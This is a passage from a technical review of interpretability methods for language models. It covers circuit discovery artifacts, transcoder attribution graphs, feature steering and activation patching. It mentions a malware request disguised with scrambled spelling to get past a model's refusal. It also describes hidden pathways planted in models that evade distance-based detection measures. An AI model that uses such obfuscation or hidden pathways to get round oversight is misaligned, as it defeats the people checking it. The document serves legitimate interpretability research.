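The clearest examples of circuits that behave differently in isolation come from weight-sparse models, which researchers train with most weights fixed at zero to make them easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained such models on Python code, with as few as one weight in a thousand non-zero. The circuits found with learned masks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. They could still do the task when the rest of the model was mean-ablated, and ablating the circuits themselves severely damaged performance.

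A 2026 replication on three simple English tasks also found smaller circuits in most cases. These circuits looked easy to interpret, but several did not match what the full model was doing.

In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The replication changed the task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes. The larger size is some evidence that the nonsense circuit is artificial, but its accuracy alone would give a researcher no reason to doubt it.

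The circuit for the real pronoun task was also misleading. One head attends strongly to the name in the full model but evenly to every word in the circuit, as head 10.7 probably does in the three-edge circuit. The circuit works because it keeps only value channels that respond to names and hardly to anything else. In another case, a node separated questions from statements in the isolated circuit but not in the full model.

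Another task tested whether circuits generalise. Given a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to continue with "him" or "her", matching the first name. The search used only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches with different seeds, 77 found circuits that reached the required loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave it 81% on average.

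Part of the problem was the final layer norm, which scales up what remains after an ablation. If this scaling were tenfold, a circuit that contributes only 0.3 to a logit difference of 3 could produce the full 3 when run alone, while removing it from the intact model would reduce the difference by about 10%. Fixing the scale at its value in the intact model made the circuits in the replication much larger. It improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another, so it does not solve the whole problem.

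These results do not refute the original circuits, because the replication used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original study. The original study also provides evidence that does not depend on its search. One of its circuits measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Additional text dilutes this average, so the mechanism should fail on long lists. The full model did fail on them. Because the circuit predicted this unexpected error, it is much less likely to be an artifact of the search.

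### Masks on random weights

Earlier work on image recognition shows that a mask can produce an accurate network without any training of the weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each random weight a score, kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trained only the scores. In a large random network, they found a subnetwork that matched a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, on the ImageNet benchmark.

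Their explanation also relies on counting. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. The proof by Chen and colleagues uses a similar argument, but the networks here had learned nothing before the search. The existence of many working subgraphs is therefore weak evidence that a model uses them.

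This comparison is limited because a mask over individual weights has many more options than a mask over a transformer's edges, and a random image network is very different from a trained language model. Only the randomised-network control, run on the model in question, can show how much task performance a particular search can create. *Break It Down* (2023), a study of subnetworks in trained models, included this control by repeating its mask training on randomly initialised models.

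A circuit that is easy to interpret needs the same check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scoring can rate features as meaningful even when they come from a randomly initialised language model.

### Different circuits with a shared mechanism

Circuits can also differ because the discovery method chooses arbitrarily between interchangeable edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which the prompt contains a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and the model has to continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each word is and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

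The overlap between circuits from different bands averaged 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. It was only slightly higher between circuits from the same band, at 0.39 to 0.80, so the differences between bands are little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues also added the edges found for only one band to the core common to all conditions. Those edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common core lacked.

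To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

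However, this control cannot show whether a model has two mechanisms for the same task, because circuits for the two mechanisms would also work on each other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer results are consistent with both parallel pathways and different selections of parts from one computation, and that only ablating several circuits could provide specific evidence for parallel pathways. Their necessity tests are evidence against a complete second pathway outside each circuit, since ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest.

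Many explanations can fit the same behaviour, even in a small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 with perfect accuracy. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 different ways on average. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

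These counts include every subgraph that gives the right answers, so some circuits may consist of a smaller one plus edges that do nothing. But keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to predict or control behaviour may not need a unique explanation.

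### What would separate the explanations

Suppose two circuits, A and B, can each do the task alone. The most informative test is to ablate the parts that belong only to A, then the parts that belong only to B, and finally both circuits.

| Explanation | Ablating only A's own parts | Activity inside the isolated circuit | Meaning of a weak effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel mechanisms | Behaviour survives until B is ablated too | Close to that in the full model | A is real, but the model can also use B |
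| One computation, divided in different ways | Behaviour weakens | Partly the same | The parts removed are interchangeable or contribute little |
| Circuit created by the search | No reliable prediction | Different from that in the full model | The model probably does not rely on A |

If the model still shows the behaviour without A, the researcher should freeze the parts of B at their activity in the intact model to rule out self-repair. It also helps to test prompts on which the circuit and a plausible shortcut would give different answers, such as the same-gender prompts in the weight-sparse replication. If the circuit follows the shortcut on these prompts and the model does not, the circuit is wrong, even if it scores well on the original prompts.

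By these standards, the two IOI circuits look more like two selections of edges from the same computation than like parallel mechanisms, though nobody has reported a test that ablates only the edges unique to one circuit. The three-edge circuit looks like an artifact of the search.

### Searching for alternatives

A researcher with a faithful circuit and a weak necessity result can check for these problems as follows:

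1. **Rerun discovery.** Change the random seed while keeping the prompts, then change the prompts while keeping the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Require the circuit to match the full output distribution as well as the right answer.
2. **Penalise overlap.** Search again with a penalty for reusing edges, and increase it until accuracy begins to fall. Compare the overlap with the amount expected for random circuits of the same sizes, and report it for both nodes and edges.
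3. **Test intersections and unions.** Run the edges common to all circuits, those found in most runs, and those found in any run. In an intersection, keep only edges on a complete path from input to output. If most of the behaviour survives in the edges common to most runs, make the claim about those edges.
4. **Ablate the circuits separately and together.** Include the test that removes only one circuit's own parts. If ablating the union has a strong effect but ablating each circuit alone has a weak one, the circuits can probably stand in for each other.
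5. **Compare the circuit with the intact model.** Check the attention patterns and the activity of important nodes, and repeat the sufficiency test with the layer norm scale fixed. Then ablate random subsets of the complement and report the spread and the worst result.
6. **Try to find a circuit that should not exist.** Run the same search on the trained model with nonsense answers, and on a randomised model with the real answers. The randomised model has no useful behaviour to imitate, so the search has to aim for the correct answer instead of the model's output. If either search finds a circuit of similar size and accuracy, the original circuit's sufficiency score is not evidence that the model uses it.

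## Testing circuits traced through a replacement model

The circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads, MLPs or the edges between them. An MLP is often too coarse a unit because it has many unrelated functions, and even a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore trace circuits of features. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or a rhyme with "stayed".

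Researchers find features by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activity from a few active features. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it imitates what the MLP computes. A circuit of transcoder features is therefore a circuit in a substitute for the model, and a weak intervention effect may mean that the substitute works differently from the original.

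### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, which on its own is only a rough copy of the original. The best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

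To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy. They add each MLP's reconstruction error, which is the difference between its real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer norm scale at the values the original model has on that prompt. The corrected copy then matches the original's activity and output exactly, and the input to each feature is a simple sum:

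input to a feature = contributions of earlier features + contributions of the prompt's tokens + contributions of reconstruction errors + a constant.

An earlier feature's contribution is its activity multiplied by a fixed connection weight. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which traces how the model arrived at one output for one prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making these graphs with open-weight models.

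To measure how much one node influences a distant one, Ameisen and colleagues scale the edges into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path and add up the products. If feature A supplies 40% of B's input and B supplies 50% of C's, this path adds 0.2 to A's influence on C. Influence predicts the size of an effect but not its direction, because it ignores the signs of the edges.

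The replacement model matches the original exactly only on the unedited prompt, so researchers test the graph by editing features in the original model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes a "Texas" feature. When researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the edited features belong to the transcoder, while the effect appears in the original model. The test is therefore partly independent of the replacement model.

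### Why an edit can do less than expected

Part of the signal may travel through the reconstruction errors. Ablating the "Texas" feature leaves in place any information about Texas that the transcoder failed to capture. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the model refuses a request for malware that the user has disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what led to the refusal.

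The concept may also be split across several features, in which case ablating one leaves the others in place. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve.

Suppose that the edited feature carries a share f of a signal, while errors and other features carry the rest. If later layers respond in proportion to the signal, multiplying the feature's activity by m leaves

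remaining share = 1 − f + m × f.

If a feature carries a fraction f of the signal, ablating it (m = 0) leaves 1 − f. Cancelling the whole signal requires m = −(1 − f) ÷ f, which is −1 if the feature carries half of the signal and −5 if it carries a sixth. A researcher who needs a negative multiple may therefore have a correct but incomplete account of the mechanism. The full graph already allows for this, since errors and related features have their own edges. The mistake comes from simplifying the graph to a story such as "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" and expecting one feature to carry the entire middle step.

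A graph traced through a replacement model leaves out any effect a feature has on where attention heads attend. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". If a researcher ablates the features for "Aunt" and keeps the attention patterns fixed, the heads will still copy "Sally", and the effect will probably be weak.

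How much fixing the attention patterns matters depends on the behaviour. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied changing whether a model refuses a request by steering it, which means pushing its activity in a chosen direction. Steering worked mainly through what attention heads copy and hardly at all through where they attend, so fixed attention patterns would hide little of that effect.

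Finally, self-repair can weaken the effect of an edit. The graph does not predict this, because it contains only features that are active on the original prompt and treats the layer norm scale as constant.

### How well Anthropic's graphs predicted the effects

The transcoder features in *Circuit Tracing* can write to many layers, so adding a change at every layer could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore chose a range of layers, calculated the changed MLP outputs for that range in advance, and held the MLPs at those values. Only later layers could respond to the change, and they kept attention patterns fixed throughout.

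The choice of layer range affects the result. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its features for "Analytics" act mostly through features from layer 13 onwards that promote the letters of the acronym. If the range includes those layers, the edit cannot change these later features, so its effect shrinks. For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues used the range that reduced the logit of "DAG" the most, so the effects they published for this prompt are the largest they found.

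They usually reversed a feature's activity (m = −1) instead of setting it to zero, because ablation was often too weak to change the model's answer. Even reversal had only a minor effect for the feature that promotes "A" as the second letter, and they needed m = −5 to see an effect. They attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, while the group for "D" had six. The second-letter feature also acts indirectly, through features that promote "DA".

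Some edits changed one part of an answer and left another intact, as the graph predicted. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active.

For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, this time using the same three-layer range relative to each feature. The rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on later features and the measured change in their activity was 0.72. Some of this agreement results from the method itself. If feature A excites B and B excites C, fixed attention patterns nearly guarantee that ablating A will reduce B, so only the change in C is a real test of the graph.

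Agreement between the corrected copy and the original model also declines with distance from the change. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The match became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, which they suspect is due to the frozen layer norm scale. A missing effect on a feature one or two layers later is therefore stronger evidence against a graph than a weak effect on the final answer.

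### Predicted and measured effects in an image model

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in four steps. They made 86 graphs, each explaining the activity of one feature. From each graph, they took the 30 most influential features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the change in the input to each of the other 29. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention patterns change.

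The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.68 (range 0.35 to 0.90) for graphs that explained an image feature and 0.55 for those that explained a text feature. For two other image models, the averages were 0.62 and 0.58. The graphs came from the paper's case studies, so they are not a random sample of what the method produces.

These correlations support using the graphs as a guide to which features matter most, but they are much weaker evidence about any single edge. Pairs of features with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in their measured effects. One unexpectedly weak effect is therefore not enough to reject a graph, although a path of weak effects would be much harder to explain if the graph were correct.

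Reconstruction error does not explain all of the disagreement. In the graphs for image features, earlier features supplied 46% of the target's input on average, and error terms, which included features that the search had not traced further, supplied 30%. For text features, the figures were 84% and 3.5%. The text graphs left much less of the input unexplained, but their predictions were worse. Mazur and colleagues link this to a wide spread in measured effects among text features with low or moderate predicted influence.

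A graph can also predict that an edit will have no effect. Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. They expected that reversing it on prompts for a dog would not produce a cat, because other features still pushed the output toward a dog, and it produced none in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat in 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of images, even though they suppressed the dog features less strongly.

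### Attributions that agree with each other

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found much weaker agreement between predicted and measured effects. They used a sparse autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 small and trained probes to tell from the autoencoder's features whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and two gradient methods to score each feature's contribution to the probes' output. To measure the features' effects on GPT-2 itself, they changed each feature's activity and recorded the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

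When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). But SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28 across 116 features, and none of the methods reliably predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that an intervention will work.

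The result is weaker evidence against attribution graphs because these scores explain the probe's output, not GPT-2's word predictions. A feature can help a probe classify a review as positive without making GPT-2 more likely to output "wonderful".

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the attribution scores identified the features whose activity had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance. Attribution graphs have a similar limitation, because by default they omit features whose inactivity matters. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two prompts and including features that are active on either.

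### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used feature interventions to test whether language models plan words without writing the plan down. They set two conditions for an internal representation of a future word or concept:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, not just as the next token.
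- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word or concept.

Reading a future word from a model's activity satisfies neither condition, because the model may not use that information.

The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model (14B) chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The 4B and 8B models did so less often, and the two smallest always chose "a".

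Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero on prompts that a model had completed correctly, and multiplied them by 5 on prompts where it had failed. When the right article was "an", zeroing the features lowered its probability and amplifying them raised it, while amplifying random features did not. When the right article was "a", both edits had almost no effect. The models already tend to produce "a", so that choice depends little on the planned word. The same features can therefore look essential or irrelevant depending on whether the prompt calls for the model's default answer.

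A feature for "accountant" might also raise the logit of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with all other features frozen. The effects were far weaker, so much of the original effect had passed through other features, probably those that promote "a" or "an".

They conclude that the 14B model plans in this simple sense, while the 4B and 8B models have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Amplification also worked in the two smaller models, but that shows only that these models can use the features. When they failed to write "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

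The results were similar for choosing between "is" and "are" before a number, where the 8B model also succeeded. For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the interventions had little effect, but Hanna and Ameisen had found few planning features to edit. The weak effect could mean either that the models fail to plan or that the transcoders missed the planning features.

Rhyming couplets required planning over a longer distance. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activity of the features for its rhyme by −3 and inserted features for a different rhyme at 7 times their original activity. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, whereas without steering they rhymed about 60% of the time. The 8B and 14B models therefore met the forward condition.

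To test backward planning, they removed the last word of each steered line and checked whether the rest of the line made the new rhyme more likely. With steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the steered one, so they found little sign of backward planning. Their rule for finding rhyme features missed some, which could weaken any effect. But the same edit was strong enough to change the rhyme, so a weak edit is a less likely explanation for the result.

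In a final test, the researchers steered models towards a particular word as the models continued children's stories. Larger models more often produced the word and adapted the phrase before it, as in "in the night", but only a few outputs did both and were coherent.

### Baselines, token positions and groups

Some interventions replace the original activity with the autoencoder's or transcoder's reconstruction, which changes the model even if the researcher edits no feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore encoded and decoded the activity without an edit and used that run as the baseline. Suppose the intact logit difference is 3.0, the unedited reconstruction gives 2.4, and ablating a feature gives 2.2. The total drop is 0.8, but only 0.2 of it comes from ablating the feature.

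Hanna and Ameisen avoided the problem by adding only the change to the MLP's output:

new output = original output + (new activity − old activity) × the feature's output direction.

The reconstruction error then stays in place, and an edit of zero changes nothing. In their steering experiments, Mazur and colleagues instead replaced the MLP with its transcoder and compared the resulting images with those from the unmodified model, so the differences include any effect of the replacement itself.

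The intervention should also cover the same token positions as the attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed their attribution scores at the last token, and these scores predicted the size of steering effects better for steering only that token than for steering every token. In an image model, the denoising step matters too. Suppressing a group of cat features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing the same features during the last two steps removed it from none.

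The researcher should also check that each feature is active on the prompt before ablating it, because setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. Including inactive features can make one attribution method look better than another. With the simpler of their two probes, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores for individual sentences with scores averaged over many sentences. The individual scores predicted effect sizes far better when they counted all candidate features, but not when they counted only active ones.

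If a concept is split over several features, the researcher should edit them as a group and compare the result with that of editing control groups. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features in Gemma-2-2B by how they responded to a few related prompts. In a version of the Dallas test covering all 50 US states, they suppressed the features for one state, its capital and one of its cities, and amplified those for another state. The model gave the new capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Editing random groups with the same number of features in each layer succeeded for 0.7% of pairs, and editing groups matched for predicted influence succeeded for 4.2%.

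The 72.8% is a best case, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for each pair and adjusted the strength when the default failed. They gave the control groups a similar search over strengths, so the comparison is still strong evidence that the groups matter. Larger groups were not always better, since editing the city, state and capital features together worked best for only 15% of pairs.

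A strong group effect does not always mean that the graph was needed to find the group. Mazur and colleagues tried to make FLUX draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. The model produced the requested colour in 36% of images without an edit, in 56% when they suppressed a "red" feature, and in 82% when they also suppressed three features chosen from the graph. Choosing three features instead by how often they were active together with the "red" feature gave 77%, which was not significantly different from 82%. However, suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images compared with 22%.

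### Plotting effect against strength

Published interventions use very different strengths.

| Source | Edit | Multiple of the original activity |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Suppress features for an acronym | −1 and −5 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Remove or amplify a planned word | 0 and 5 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Exchange one rhyme for another | −3 and 7 |
| Birardi and Paulo | Amplify another state's features | 20 by default |
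| Mazur and colleagues | Suppress the colour red | −80 |

Testing an intervention at only one strength can mislead, because the effect may start abruptly and a test below that point would miss it. When an edit failed, Birardi and Paulo searched for a better strength by measuring how far the output distribution had moved at several strengths, finding the interval where it moved fastest, and trying more values there.

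It is better to plot the effect of multiplying a feature's activation by a range of values that includes 1 (no edit), 0 (ablation) and several values on either side. If the behaviour weakens steadily between 1 and 0, the feature contributes to it in the intact model. If nothing changes until −20, the feature can influence the output under a large edit, but the plot gives little reason to think that the model normally depends on it. Such an edit may also put the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

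Xie and Al-Moubayed tried steering strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the features' median activity when active. They chose the smallest that clearly shifted the predictions of a probe in a later layer without pushing too many of them close to 0 or 1. They also scaled the change for each feature, since some features are normally much more active than others.

Researchers should report the strength of an edit relative to both the feature's activity on the prompt and its usual range, because the first alone doesn't show how unusual the edit is. For a feature that typically reaches 10 when active, multiplying an activity of 0.5 by 20 only brings it to its usual level, while multiplying an activity of 10 by 20 raises it to 200.

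## Recognising strong effects that come from an unnatural state

A researcher who gets a weak effect can often get a stronger one by intervening harder, for example by multiplying a feature by a larger number, zeroing more heads, or training an algorithm to find the edit that changes the answer most. But a harder intervention can put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. The answer may then change because the network is using parts it does not normally use, or because it no longer works properly, and in both cases a wrong circuit can appear to be correct.

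### A patch that activates an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that shows how a patch can give the right answer through the wrong parts. Their patches replace only part of a component's activity, the part that lies along one direction. For a direction v of length 1,

new activity = old activity + (amount of v in the other run − amount of v in this run) × v.

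The network takes a number x and stores it in three hidden units as (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit could change the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5.

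| Direction patched | Hidden activity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the patch on the third unit, although neither of its two units affects the output when patched alone. The first unit's value differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second unit, giving it a value it never has in an ordinary run.

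Transformer MLPs have plenty of room for such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues tested MLP 8 on the IOI task. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. They took the patches from prompts with the first two names in the opposite order. The table shows the average share of the logit difference lost.

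| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | All activity at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever does not affect the name movers' queries, and all three patches reverse the model's preference. In MLP 8, most of the effect depends on activity that cannot reach the output, and patching the whole MLP slightly increases the model's preference for the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect does not require anything the MLP has learned.

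They expect the problem to be common. When one component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, every MLP in between also reads that signal, so some direction in the MLP's activity varies with the signal. Another direction can write the same signal back to the stream. A patch that combines the two directions seems to work whether or not the MLP belongs to the circuit.

### The dispute over how often this happens

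Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are common, but consider them a normal part of how networks represent information rather than illusions.

They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because even the third unit of the toy network fails it. Part of that unit's direction has no effect on the output, since adding 2 to the third unit and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

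This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, the output is 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, because with only one output, every direction has the same connected part once rescaled. The toy network is therefore a poor guide to how the test performs on an MLP with 768 outputs.

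Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is more relevant to how often the problem occurs. The patch in MLP 8 made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. But the logit difference on this task averages about 3.5 without the patch, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects this large could together reverse the answer.

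A second experiment, on recalling facts in GPT-2 XL, is more open to criticism because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Training may therefore have found only a direction that produces one particular answer. They avoided this problem in the IOI experiment by testing the direction on new names and sentence templates.

Under either interpretation, the patch's strong effect is poor evidence that the intact model depends on MLP 8, since patching the whole MLP does not weaken the behaviour. The MLP could still contain two relevant signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

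### Harmless and harmful divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce unnatural activity. It proves that replacing individual coordinates will eventually produce activity outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. For example, if natural activity fills a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper also tests three common methods on real models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three produced activity that differed measurably from the natural distribution.

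Such divergence is harmless to a claim about the model's output if it doesn't affect later layers. It is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs. Even then, it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works.

In one of their examples, a small network labels an input A if any of three hidden units is active, and B otherwise. Adding the average difference between the classes to two B inputs makes the network label both A. On one input, the edit activates a unit that natural A inputs also activate, but on the other it activates only a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The same edit can therefore work through the normal mechanism on one prompt and through a pathway that natural inputs don't use on another.

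An edit can also have no visible effect in one context but change the model's answer in another. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, although nobody can test every context.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS training, based on the distance between the edited activity and the average natural activity in runs where the relevant variables already have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the interventions less successful. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone reduced the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes outside the training set. But a hidden pathway may still be active when divergence is reduced, and they left open how to recognise the harmful cases.

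*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. If a patch moves activity far from its natural distribution, the library labels the patch harmless when its effect is small and pernicious when its effect is large. However, patching a correct circuit should also have a large effect. This labelling rule also assumes that distance from natural activity is a good warning sign.

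### Pathways planted in language models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested that assumption by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Each pathway has units that respond to one direction in a later MLP's input, but only above a threshold just beyond the highest value on any benchmark prompt. The pathways are therefore inactive on all these prompts, but an intervention can activate them.

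The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions, mostly on the tasks of choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king". They then repeated each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. They counted an intervention as a success through the wrong mechanism if it produced the intended answer only when the pathways were on.

They then tested whether various measures could identify these cases among all successful interventions. The distance columns below show two measures that compare the edited activity with similar natural activity at the same location.

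| Planted pathway | How it changes the answer | AUC of distance, gender task | AUC of clamping, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Through new neurons | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Hijacking | Through one existing neuron | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Distributed | Through 64 existing neurons | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.96 |
| In-range | Through 128 existing neurons, each within its natural range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.94 |

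An AUC below 0.5 means that edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activity than those that succeeded through the genuine one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger edit. On verb agreement, the same two measures never exceeded 0.62. A researcher who rejected only the most unnatural-looking edits would therefore have kept many of the misleading ones.

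The clamping test looks at later activity instead:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its range in natural runs that give the same answer as the intervention, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron to stay within its range.
3. Divide the resulting fall in the logit difference by the median size of the logit difference in natural runs.

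For example, suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4 in favour of the new answer, clamping lowers it to 1, and the natural median is 3. The score is (4 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1, which means that the part of the effect that depended on out-of-range activity is as large as the model's preference on a typical prompt.

The test works well on the first three kinds of pathway, but they are easy cases. Clamping the silent neurons turns them off, which is nearly the same operation Liu and Chen used to identify the wrong-mechanism successes. The in-range pathways are harder to detect because each neuron's activity is normal and only the combination is unusual. Clamping scored at most 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models.

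A second version of the test first moves the later activity to the nearest combination typical of similar natural runs, then clamps it. This raised the AUC for in-range pathways to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. On the gender task, the AUC was only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, so neither version can rule out a hidden pathway.

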